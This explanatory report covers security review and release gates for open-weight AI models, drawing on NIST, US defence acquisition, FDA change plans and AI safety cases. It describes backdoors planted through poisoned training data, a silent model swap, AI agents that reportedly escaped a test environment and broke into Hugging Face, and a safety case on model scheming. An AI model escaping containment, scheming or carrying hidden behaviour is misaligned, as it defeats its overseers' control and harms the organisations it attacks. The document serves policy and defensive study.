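# Security review at release gates for AI models whose weights can be copied

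## Release gates, security assurance and model weights

A release gate is a fixed point that a system may not pass until a named person or body has reviewed specified evidence and approved the system. Governments have long used such gates when they buy weapons and computer systems, and AI laboratories now hold similar reviews before they release a model. The reviewers want assurance. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a 2018 guide for federal agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim about security or privacy holds.

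A security review assesses a system at one point in time, but its conclusions have to hold for years. This is manageable for an ordinary computer system, because the officials who approved it can inspect it again or switch it off. It is harder for an AI model whose developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy and alter them.

### The four parts of a gate

*Security Considerations in the System Development Life Cycle* (Kissel, Stine and colleagues, 2008) describes "control gates" as set points where managers evaluate a system and decide whether the project should continue, change direction or stop. NIST withdrew the guide in 2019 but kept the idea in its newer framework. A gate consists of a decision point, evidence, a decision-maker and the power to refuse.

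Suppose a government agency wants a new payroll system. On the last day before the system starts paying staff, a senior official decides whether it may operate and takes personal responsibility for the risk. The official bases the decision on what NIST calls the authorization package, which holds at least a summary, the security and privacy plans, an assessment of how well the protections work, and a plan for fixing known weaknesses. If the official refuses, the agency may not put the system into operation, or must stop all activity on it if it is already running.

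Such a file can be quite mundane. NIST's *Assessing and Mitigating the Risks to a Hypothetical Computer System*, a chapter of its 1995 security handbook, assesses an invented agency's payroll system. Clerks type in every time sheet twice so that a program can compare the two versions, supervisors may not approve their own hours, and technicians back up the server every night. The assessors judged the checks against falsified time sheets imperfect but adequate. They were less satisfied with the passwords, which travelled unencrypted across the office network, so anyone with a PC on it could capture one and file hours in a clerk's name.

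An official who read this might refuse approval, or approve on condition that the agency encrypts the passwords first. NIST's framework allows such conditions. It also lets the official set an expiry date, list events that will reopen the decision, and rescind an approval if the agency breaks its terms. The review is only advice if nobody can refuse approval, and the applicant can choose what to show if nobody has stated in advance what evidence is necessary. US defence buyers call their decision points milestones, and federal agencies call the signed acceptance of risk an authorization to operate.

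### Two questions called "security review"

"Security review" can mean checking whether a system is safe from attack, as the payroll assessors did, or whether releasing it would help attackers harm someone else. The second question rarely comes up for payroll software, but it is often the main one for an AI model that can find flaws in other people's programs.

Whether a system is secure and whether releasing its model would help attackers are separate questions. A laboratory may guard its servers well and still offer the public a model that makes break-ins easier. Reviewers can judge a system's security by inspecting passwords, access rights and backups. To learn whether a release would help attackers, they have to test what the model can do in hostile hands and compare the result with what attackers can already do without it. The difference is the marginal risk of the release.

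In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether to restrict models that developers publish in full. In its *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time, and also too little to rule them out for the future. Models have become far more capable since, so this finding is now mostly of historical interest. The agency's point that restrictions work best before release is still relevant, because it may be impossible to remove a capability from circulation entirely once it appears in a published model.

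When a developer keeps a model private because publishing it would help attackers, the security of the developer's servers determines whether a thief could steal the weights and publish them anyway.

### Weights, hosted models and further training

A model's weights are numbers that a program adjusts repeatedly during training, using enormous amounts of text or other data, until the model's answers improve. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model. Some models need specialised servers, but Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that others are small enough for a personal device.

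With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests to it. The provider can watch for misuse, filter answers, close accounts or quickly replace the model. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the weights, but the model is not necessarily open source in the usual sense. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who call their models "open" keep back the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

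Users can also access an open-weight model through a hosted service. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, describes businesses that run such models on their own machines and sell access to them. The business running the servers can monitor and filter use, but the original developer generally cannot.

Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on new examples. A hospital might do this to teach a model its record-keeping style, and a criminal might do it to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Either costs very little compared with the original training. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through small, seemingly harmless changes that standard tests often failed to flag. Safeguards outside the weights are even easier to remove. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is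 a separate program, so a person who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out.

### Four assumptions behind a one-time review

An approval remains useful only while the conditions it rests on still hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that every certificate name those conditions, such as the model version and the safety settings, and stop being valid when one of them changes materially. A one-time review rests on similar conditions even if nobody writes them down. The four that matter most here are that the thing reviewed stays the same, its owner knows where it runs, the owner can change or withdraw it, and its surroundings stay roughly the same.

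Even with ordinary software, the version reviewed may not be the version in use. *SoK* (2026), a study of the Common Criteria (an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products), notes that an evaluation takes months while many vendors now ship new versions every week or every day. By the time the certificate arrives, the version it covers is long out of date. The vendor at least makes all of those changes, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it without telling anyone. Reviewers can try to prepare for this by testing what the model could become. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover harmful further training, but researchers do not yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

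A security review can remain valid when a system is copied. NIST allows one "type authorization" to cover many installations of the same system, such as a standard financial system used in several offices. The copies must be identical in the respects that matter for security and run in defined environments, and an official at each site must accept the risk of using the system there. A public download guarantees none of these conditions. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot tell who runs it or for what purpose, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that this makes it hard even for researchers to study the harms and benefits.

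Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate the power to withdraw. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. A developer can stop distributing weights, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also states that nobody can recall weights after release. This changes the gate, because the official in the payroll example can still say no a year later, and a developer who has published the weights cannot. A provider that hosts its model can act on bad news, though hosting does not guarantee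 that it will.

The last assumption concerns the system's surroundings. NIST lists changes in them that may call for a new decision, including a move to a new building, a new law, or credible news that someone is targeting the organisation. For an AI model, the surroundings include other models. NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a new capability appearing in the leading closed models and reaching open ones. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI put this lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the lag was four to seven months for cyber capabilities alone. The two figures measure different things, so they do not establish a trend, but both are short compared with the working life of a payroll system.

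Reviewers' judgment of a release can become outdated. A finding that the release would add danger may be too strict six months later, when other open models can do the same things. Users may also discover better ways to train the model or connect it to stronger tools, which would make a finding of harmlessness too lax.

How badly the four assumptions fail depends on the case. The provider of a hosted model may change it often, but knows where it runs and can take it down. A developer who publishes weights gives up both that knowledge and that control. US defence acquisition, the US government's 2026 review of frontier models, the open-weight releases of OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Z.ai and Moonshot, and the EU AI Act test the assumptions under quite different conditions.

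### What it costs to refuse a release

Open weights make reviews less reliable, but they also bring benefits that are lost when a release is refused. Without those benefits, the sensible policy would be to refuse every release.

One benefit of releasing weights is outside scrutiny, since people who have them can study a model's inner workings and alter it to see what happens, which a hosted service seldom allows. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by August 2026, goes further and argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so their enthusiasm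 should be treated with some caution. But the letter does concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* also recognises the research benefit.

Copyable weights also let a company run a model on its own machines without sending its documents to a third party, which matters a good deal for medical records or trade secrets. Cooley's lawyers warn that the company then takes on the work of securing the system and monitoring its use.

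The most concrete evidence that open weights help defenders comes from a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, whose website distributes many of the world's open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that autonomous AI agents broke into part of its systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, these were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a testing environment. Hugging Face's staff first gave the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an intruder or an investigator sends it. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also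 kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's own systems. This is one incident, reported by a company with a stake in open models. Hugging Face also said that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Open weights also put pressure on prices. Any company with servers can offer the same model, and *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from the Manhattan Institute think tank, describes how competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Cybernews reports that the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. That is one firm's figure for one kind of work, but it suggests how much money can be at stake.

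A release gate can block publication of a model's weights and still let the public use the model as a hosted service. NTIA considered a rule that would allow only hosted access, which would preserve most everyday uses but rule out private copies, close inspection and competing hosts. The agency was wary of banning the publication of weights, partly because a ban would also limit the research that could show whether the danger was real.

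## Security review at the milestones of US defence acquisition

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) runs one of the oldest formal systems of release gates. The gates protect the Department as a buyer. Officials judge whether a system should get more funding, whether it works and whether an enemy could break into it. They do not normally consider whether the public should have access to it. If the system contains an open-weight model, the public already has access to that model.

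### Milestones A, B and C

A large weapon programme must pass three main decision points. At Milestone A, a senior official called the milestone decision authority lets the programme start maturing its technology, often by building prototypes. Milestone B opens full engineering development, and Milestone C opens production and delivery to military units. A new radio might be little more than a concept at Milestone A, a working prototype at Milestone B and a finished design at Milestone C. The official can refuse approval at any of the three, and can also adjust the paperwork. The 2015 version of the Department of Defense's main acquisition instruction let these officials tailor the department's rules to each programme, within the limits of the law.

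Under the Department of Defense's *Information Assurance (IA) in the Defense Acquisition System* (2004), the programme manager of every system that the forces could not do without had to set out its security in an information assurance strategy. Reviewers had to examine the strategy before each milestone decision, programme review and contract award. The manager also rated the system by its importance, from vital for combat down to day-to-day business, and by whether its information was classified, sensitive or public. The rules did not cover a weapon's built-in computers if they had no connection to an outside network. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), from the Department's information centre for cybersecurity, still listed the instruction in November 2025.

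The modern equivalent is the cybersecurity strategy. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity for Acquisition Decision Authorities and Program Managers* (2020) requires the Department's chief information officer to approve the strategy for the largest programmes before any milestone decision or contract award. The chief information officer of the service or agency concerned approves most other strategies, according to AcqNotes' *Cybersecurity Strategy*, a reference page for acquisition staff. A draft is due when the programme asks companies to bid for development work, so bidders can see early what protections they will have to build. The final version needs approval at Milestone B.

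The 2020 rules also tie security more closely to specific threats. The manager must choose protections against the threats in an intelligence assessment and record what would happen if an attacker got through. This duty lasts until the Department scraps the system, which for a ship or aircraft can be decades after Milestone C, the last of the three lettered gates. The regular security decisions in those years come from a separate process, the authorization to operate.

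### One gate for software

Milestones suit equipment whose design is settled before production begins. Software design is rarely settled, so the Department of Defense created a separate pathway for it, described in *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). The pathway has a planning phase and an execution phase instead of the three milestones. To enter planning, a programme needs only a signed decision to use the pathway and a draft statement of what the users need, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Software Acquisition*.

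The main gate lies between the two phases. To pass it, the programme needs an approved statement of needs, an agreement on how users will take part, an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. The acquisition strategy includes the cybersecurity strategy. The decision authority, usually the acquisition chief of the service or agency, then confirms that the plans and resources are good enough to begin. The chief should delegate such decisions to the lowest practical level.

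After that, the programme has a year from its first spending on development to show that the software works in operational use, and must deliver improvements at least once a year. Users also judge each year whether the improvements arrived in time and justified the money, but this "value assessment" has little to do with security. During execution, the programme relies on automated security tests, monitoring and repeated checks of its own development tools, and works with the official who authorizes the system. Each programme also sends data to headquarters twice a year, but the Department promises not to use it for programme oversight.

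The software gate is therefore mostly a review of plans. A programme could pass it with a sound strategy for using an AI model and choose the model itself months later. Some systems that contain software still go through milestones. The code for a new aircraft, for example, can follow the software pathway while the aircraft goes through Milestones A, B and C.

### Seven steps to an authorization to operate

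Every system needs an authorization before operational use, whichever route it takes. In March 2014, the Department of Defense replaced its information-assurance certification process with the Risk Management Framework, a version of the NIST process used to approve the payroll system. The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

Suppose a repair depot on an army base wants an AI assistant, run on its own servers, that reads mechanics' reports and suggests which spare parts to order. In the first step, the depot decides who is responsible for what, lists the kinds of information the assistant will handle and traces each from creation to deletion. In the second, it rates how much harm would follow if the information leaked, someone altered it or the system went down. A false order for brake pads could keep a truck off the road, while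 a leaked one may be harmless, so the depot might rate integrity above secrecy.

In the third step, the depot uses the ratings to select protections, known as controls, from a standard catalogue. These include limits on who may log in, records of what users do and encryption of stored files. The depot may drop or change controls that make no sense for its system, but it has to document each deviation. It then implements the controls, and in the fifth step an assessor tests whether they work. Any weakness that the depot cannot fix at once goes into a "plan of action and milestones", a dated list of repairs unrelated to Milestones A, B and C.

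In the sixth step, the authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk, with the same options as the official in the payroll example. The milestone decision authority makes a separate decision, so a weapon could be approved for production but not for operation on a network. Monitoring, the seventh step, continues for as long as the system runs.

Under the Department of Defense's 2020 rules, programmes renew this authorization at least every three years. Before each renewal, the manager must review an intelligence assessment, less than twelve months old, of the system's weaknesses. A serious new threat between renewals should prompt a fresh risk assessment. The official can also grant a continuous authorization to a software programme with strong automated monitoring.

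DAU's *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework* distinguishes "assess" from "authorize". The Department authorizes whole systems, but many smaller components need only be assessed, with the results added to the file of the system that will contain them. The Department puts AI models in this second group.

### Where an AI model fits

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) divides an AI system into the model and the "infrastructure layer" that hosts it, such as servers, networks and monitoring tools. Only the infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate. The model goes through a lighter process called Assess Only, and the resulting evidence is added to the infrastructure's authorization file. That evidence should include where the model came from, how it was trained, what security scans found, how it performed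 in tests and which software components it contains.

This arrangement depends on where the official draws the system boundary, the line around everything a single authorization covers. At the depot, the boundary would enclose the servers and the model running on them. If the assistant exchanges data with a parts warehouse outside the boundary, the depot and the warehouse need an agreement about the connection. Without one, the warehouse's defenders might mistake the assistant's requests for an attack.

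The model can also inherit controls from the infrastructure. If the servers already restrict logins and record every request, the depot does not have to build those protections again for each model. This saves a lot of work and is sensible for many risks. Inherited controls help protect the weights, but they cannot show whether the model has a hidden flaw.

A second depot may want to reuse the first one's authorization, a practice the Department calls reciprocity. The second depot still has to read the evidence and decide whether it fits the new use. Similar limits apply to cloud services. A general federal approval is enough for a service that handles public information, but one that handles more sensitive material needs extra controls.

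The original rating of the information can become too low. One repair report reveals little, but an assistant that summarises thousands of them could reveal which units have no working trucks. The Tailoring Guide therefore recommends that owners examine the system's output at least at every re-authorization and consider a higher rating. The authorizing official makes the final decision.

Security teams must also review the controls at least once a year. The guide does not apply retroactively, so a system already in operation does not have to go back through the process, but its owners should apply the new advice during the annual review and, where feasible, when they upgrade. This is a reasonable compromise for a large organisation, although an older AI system might run for some time on evidence that reviewers would not accept for a new one.

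Authorization is compulsory, but the guide's advice on tailoring it to AI is mostly optional, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. The Department concedes that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

For copyable models, the guide's most important provision is that adding a replacement model to an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization", although the security team must check the new model and the authorizing official can demand a new decision. The guide also states that authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though they should take test results into account. But a model's performance and security are hard to separate. One threat described in the guide is an attacker who tampers with training data so that a particular input later triggers hidden behaviour. A model with such a backdoor could do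 very well on performance tests and pass a scan for known software flaws.

The Tailoring Guide also warns that an attacker might copy the model, train a substitute to practise on, or check that an attack works before using it. If the weights are public, the attacker can download the model itself. An assessor should probably treat these threats as certain from the first day, which makes the controls around the model, such as limits on what its output can trigger, more important.

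### A paper test of the software pathway

The Department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, which makes it more important to know whether programmes can follow all this guidance. To test this without waiting years for real programmes to succeed or fail, Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, invented two programmes and followed each through the planning phase of the software pathway. The first combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The second is ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights from fixed rules and known data. If the guidance worked for the flight planner but not for the targeting system, that would suggest the problem was specific to AI.

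The study covered five concerns: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, management after delivery, and human oversight. For each, it checked whether the 20 policy documents collected specified what a programme office should write, who was responsible and when to decide, and rated the guidance "explicit", "partial" or "absent". For the targeting system, the guidance was explicit only on testing, largely because of supplementary guidance from the Department's AI office, and partial on the other four concerns. The same documents were generally adequate for the flight planner.

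The gap in traceability is the most serious for a programme that uses someone else's weights. Programme offices have clear duties to secure their development tools and suppliers, but Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to record the exact data, training settings, weights and software behind each release. Without that record, investigators might not be able to tell whether a bad targeting recommendation was caused by a bug, poisoned data, tampered weights or a component from an untrustworthy supplier. The office might also struggle to go back to a known good version.

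Government-wide guidance on buying AI covers continued testing after delivery, return to an earlier version, and standards that a new version must meet. But the researchers found no defined level of drift, meaning a decline in performance as conditions change, at which a programme must retrain its model or seek a new authorization. Without such triggers, they warn, staff may treat a major model change as a routine software update.

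These findings are plausible but limited. Only one of the two authors, the one with experience of defence acquisition, did the scoring, so another expert might have graded some items differently. The study covers only planning and does not show what real programmes do. Its introduction describes direction on data, traceability, retraining and drift as "weaker or absent", yet none of the five concerns was rated absent overall. The documents it reviews also do not include the Tailoring Guide, which calls for a model's source and training background and advises owners to set retraining conditions before operations begin. Including the guide would narrow the gaps somewhat but probably not close them, because it gives no threshold for drift and leaves the choice of evidence to each organisation.

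The Department has since issued firmer rules. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, requires offices to set measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. Software on the Department's networks must also come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains and how its makers built it, which may turn out to be the most useful change for traceability. But each office decides what counts as good performance, and the section on AI does not specify how far a result may fall before the office must retrain the model or return to the authorizing official.

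### New models within 30 days

The Department's leaders wanted faster checks, while researchers were asking for more precise ones. On January 9, 2026, the Department, under Secretary Pete Hegseth, released an AI strategy with new buying criteria meant to give the Department access to the latest version of a model within 30 days of its public release (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). The strategy also calls for quicker authorizations and more reuse of existing ones. A "barrier removal" team can waive requirements that do not come from a statute.

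Thirty days is short compared with the other intervals. An authorization can last three years, and the intelligence assessment behind it can be almost a year old when the official signs. If a supplier released a new model every three months, one system could go through a dozen models during a single authorization. The Department can keep up only if most of those models go through the lighter Assess Only process. That is reasonable in principle, since a slow review can leave soldiers with an older and possibly less secure model, but reviewers would have very little time to find a backdoor or an unexpected change in behaviour.

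The barrier team cannot waive the cybersecurity strategy for the most important systems, because federal law requires it. Assess Only is the Department's own process, so some or all of it appears to be open to waiver. The Department might never use the power in this way, but it would still be worth recording each waiver in the authorization file so that the next reviewer knows which checks did not happen.

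In section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, Congress required a risk-based framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of certain AI systems. Section 1533 sets up a team to develop other frameworks, including one on ethical principles for developing and buying models. Their effect will depend largely on how the Department carries them out, and Lee and colleagues, lawyers at Covington, expect that it may favour speed and fewer constraints on use.

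### When a derivative replaces the approved model

To see how these rules might work together, suppose the depot builds its parts assistant on an open-weight model, completes all seven steps and receives a three-year authorization. Nine months later, a contractor finds a derivative of the same model on a public website. It has been trained further on vehicle manuals and is much better with part numbers. The contractor replaces the old weights with the new ones and leaves the servers unchanged.

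| Step | What happens after the swap |
|---|---|
| Prepare | The depot repeats it only if the new model handles different information or changes who is responsible. |
| Categorize | The depot revisits the rating if the model's outputs have become more sensitive. |
| Select | The existing controls mostly stay, including those inherited from the servers. |
| Implement | The contractor installs the new file and updates the records. |
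| Assess | The security team repeats this for the model: its source, its training, scans and tests. |
| Authorize | The official decides whether the risk has changed enough to need a new authorization. |
| Monitor | This continues, but the team needs a new picture of normal behaviour. |

If the contractor reports the swap, the depot repeats one full step and perhaps parts of several others, but no milestone reopens. If the depot had followed the software pathway, the swap would count as another delivery in the execution phase. The decision authority would probably learn of it from the yearly value assessment, where a model that finds the right part more often would look like an improvement.

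The harder case is a contractor who files the change as a routine update or does not mention it. Detecting the change then depends largely on whether the depot kept a digital fingerprint of the approved file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. In practice, any alteration produces a different code. The Tailoring Guide recommends integrity checks and automatic detection of unauthorized components for models. A depot that runs them could spot the new file the same day, and signed records of a model's origin would help it find out who made the derivative.

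The security team can tell from a fingerprint that the file has changed, but not what the model has learned. To find that out, the team would need to test the derivative much as it tested the original, and also try inputs that might set off hidden behaviour. Its ordinary scanners mainly search for known software flaws, so they might find nothing. A mechanic could well be the first to notice a problem, for example if the assistant keeps recommending parts from one supplier.

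If nobody notices the swap, the next chance to catch it is the annual review, three months later in this example. A reviewer who compares the installed model with the one in the file should see the difference. One who checks only logins and encryption might not, and the mistake could then last until the authorization expires, 27 months after the swap. A second depot that reused the first one's evidence would be in a worse position, because its file could describe a model that neither depot still runs. The Department's advice on reuse deals with the review before adoption, so the depots would be wise to agree in advance to tell each other about changes.

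People outside the Department are unlikely to help catch the swap, because the original developer does not know that the depot has the model, and the maker of the derivative may be an anonymous volunteer. Under the Department of War's September instruction, offices that use outside software components must consider how trustworthy the source is, who controls the project and whether a foreign adversary could influence it. If the depot treats the derivative as such a component, which seems the natural reading, the contractor would have to answer those questions before installing it, which is better protection than trying to catch the swap afterwards.

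Once somebody finds the problem, the remedy is fairly simple. The authorizing official can order the depot to stop using the derivative, and the depot can restore the original weights if it has kept them. The guide suggests packaging models in containers, self-contained bundles of software, partly because they make it easy to return to an earlier version. The remedy works because the copies that matter to the depot are on machines it controls.

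## Approval that continues after a system enters service

In the depot example, three months could pass before the annual review caught the wrong model. Several approaches can keep an approval current between reviews. The Department can replace an authorization's expiry date with constant monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a medical device before the maker makes them. Some AI researchers want developers to write out the argument that a model is safe and revise it as the evidence changes.

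All of these need somebody who can see how a system behaves in use and change or stop it, so they suit the depot better than a developer that has published its weights.

### Authorization without an expiry date

In a 2022 memo to senior Pentagon leaders, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, DoD's senior information security officer complained that programmes concentrated on obtaining an authorization and then fell short on monitoring. Under the memo, programmes that do better can receive a continuous authorization, which has no expiry date and stays in force while the programme meets three conditions.

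The continuous monitoring condition requires the programme to have a plan for checking every security control. Automatic checks should run as close to real time as feasible, while people may check other controls less often, such as once a year. The authorizing official can see the results on a dashboard at any time. At the depot, the dashboard might show failed logins, missing patches and whether the installed model still matches its fingerprint.

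Active cyber defence means that the programme can respond to an attack while it is happening, not just scan for flaws and install patches. The official also has to stay in contact with the Department's cyber units, so that a warning from one network can help protect another.

To secure its software supply chain, the programme must build its software on an approved platform that tests for security problems during the build. It also keeps a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in each product. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, the programme can use the list to find which of its products contain it.

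DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* explains how to apply for continuous authorization. (In DevSecOps, developers, security staff and operators work as one team.) The applicant must already hold an ordinary authorization with no outstanding weakness rated "high" or "very high". Assessors then examine the platform, the working processes and the staff, and ask to see the dashboard in operation. Independent testers must try to break in within 90 days and again every year. If the authorizing official is satisfied, the official and the security chief of the service or agency present the case to the Department's chief information security officer, who decides.

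The same officer can revoke the authorization. The programme agrees in advance on thresholds that set off an alert, and its security provider investigates each alert. A problem outside the agreed limits can lead to a formal review and then to revocation. Other grounds for revocation include a bad result from outside testers, an incident caused by careless practice, or a change in how much risk the Department will accept. After revocation, the system can return to its ordinary authorization and keep running if the official agrees. This seems sensible, since the Department can act on moderate doubts without switching off a system that soldiers need.

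The approval covers a way of producing and running software, so the programme can release new versions without a fresh authorization each time. This works well for a patch to a payroll system but is harder to apply to a new AI model, because the Department of Defense (DoD) wrote the criteria for software in general. The required evidence mostly concerns vulnerabilities, intrusions and components, and might not reveal a backdoor. In its Tailoring Guide, DoD expects AI systems to change while in operation, for example when their owners add models or update the training data. The depot would therefore have to add its own tests of the model's behaviour and decide which result should raise an alarm.

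The rules also limit who can apply. DoD's *Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* focuses on "software factories", teams that build applications on a shared, approved platform. A depot that downloads a model from a public website is not a software factory, although it could perhaps get its assistant from one.

Some factories run the software they build, while others send it elsewhere. The Forge, for example, makes software for Navy ships that each have their own authorization. The factory and the ship then need agreements on delivering the software and sending back results. The ship's copy is outside the factory's own system, but the factory still receives information on how it performs.

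### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

On September 24, 2025, the Department of War announced a broader change (Friedman, 2025, *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring*). It criticised its existing Risk Management Framework for relying on static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. The new Construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Security staff switch on automated monitoring in the onboard phase, when the system enters service, and watch for threats on live dashboards from then on.

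The Construct also has ten principles, which include automation, training, reuse of other offices' assessments and attention to the controls that matter most. Much of this was already in the 2022 memo, but the Department now presents continuous monitoring as the normal way to manage any system's security, and no longer as a privilege for the best programmes. That change may be difficult. Shery Thomas, a Navy IT officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval (*New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*).

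The announcement describes aims but leaves out most of what an official would need to make a decision, such as the required evidence or the grounds for refusal. It also has no separate rules for AI models. In July 2026, the policy library of the DoW's chief information officer (CIO) still listed the Risk Management Framework and the 2022 memo, so programmes probably still depend on these older documents for the details.

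### Approving changes in advance

With a continuous authorization, the Department approves a programme's way of working and lets the programme decide on individual changes. The FDA can approve the individual changes. A company that sells a medical device in the United States normally has to go back to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is reasonable for a hip implant, but awkward for software that its maker could improve every few months by training it on more patients' data.

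In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The agency's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker wants to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update, with the results that a new version must achieve
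- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper that led to these plans used the example of intensive-care software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The software sounds an alarm when it finds a pattern that suggests the patient is becoming unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

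Under the current guidance, the maker would put that change in the description. The protocol might state which hospitals will supply new recordings, how doctors will label them, and how many real emergencies the new version must catch. It would also keep test patients out of the training data. The impact assessment would have to address the risk that a quieter alarm misses more patients in some groups, perhaps because few of them were in the training data. One answer is to require good results for each group as well as overall.

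If the retrained version passes, the maker records the results and releases it without another application. If it fails, the hospitals keep the old version. In one variation of the FDA's example, the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. This would be a better product, but the plan covered only an alarm for instability that has already begun. Prediction is a new claim, so the maker has to return to the FDA.

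The main advantage is that the maker sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result, and cannot quietly lower it after a disappointing test. This would help fill the gap that Lugo and Davis found in the defence guidance on retraining. The depot could write a similar plan for its parts assistant and accept a new version only if that version names the right part at least as often as the old one, never orders from an unapproved supplier, and passes tests for hidden behaviour.

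A plan also leaves a record that lets an inspector compare the changes the FDA approved with the changes the maker made and check the test results behind each one.

But the maker has to foresee the changes and describe them precisely. That is feasible for a single-purpose alarm but much harder for a general-purpose model, which might get better at chemistry, programming and persuasion in one update. The patients and equipment around a device can also change while the software stays the same, so somebody still has to monitor the device. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems responsibly, mentions a programme called ACR Assess-AI that monitors medical-imaging software across several healthcare facilities. If one hospital's results get worse, comparing them with results elsewhere could help show whether the cause is the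 software or something local.

### Safety cases and their upkeep

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites often have to approve one before they grant a licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says a safety case needs objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states the conditions under which the arguments hold.

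Their worked example is a hosted model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that it causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, citing its own evaluations and a report from outside testers. The scope allows for one year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus further training with about a tenth of the original computing effort. Once developments have used up this allowance, the developer must write a new case. The researchers offer the example as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

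An earlier proposal for advanced AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), would have each case cover a limited "deployment window". To extend the window, a developer would have to go through a reassessment, much as nuclear operators renew their licences. Auditors would also keep checking the case during the window and revoke the certificate if new evidence undermined it, for example if users found a way around the model's refusals that the developer had not considered.

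Under the proposal, independent experts would also write a "risk case" against the system. The idea comes from an inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, wanted safety cases to concentrate on what could go wrong. People who write a case for their own system can easily overlook its weaknesses, and a reviewer may not notice what they have left out.

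In practice, AI safety cases are still far from this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to the case, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument is that this would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation, and that tests suggested the model did not have both.

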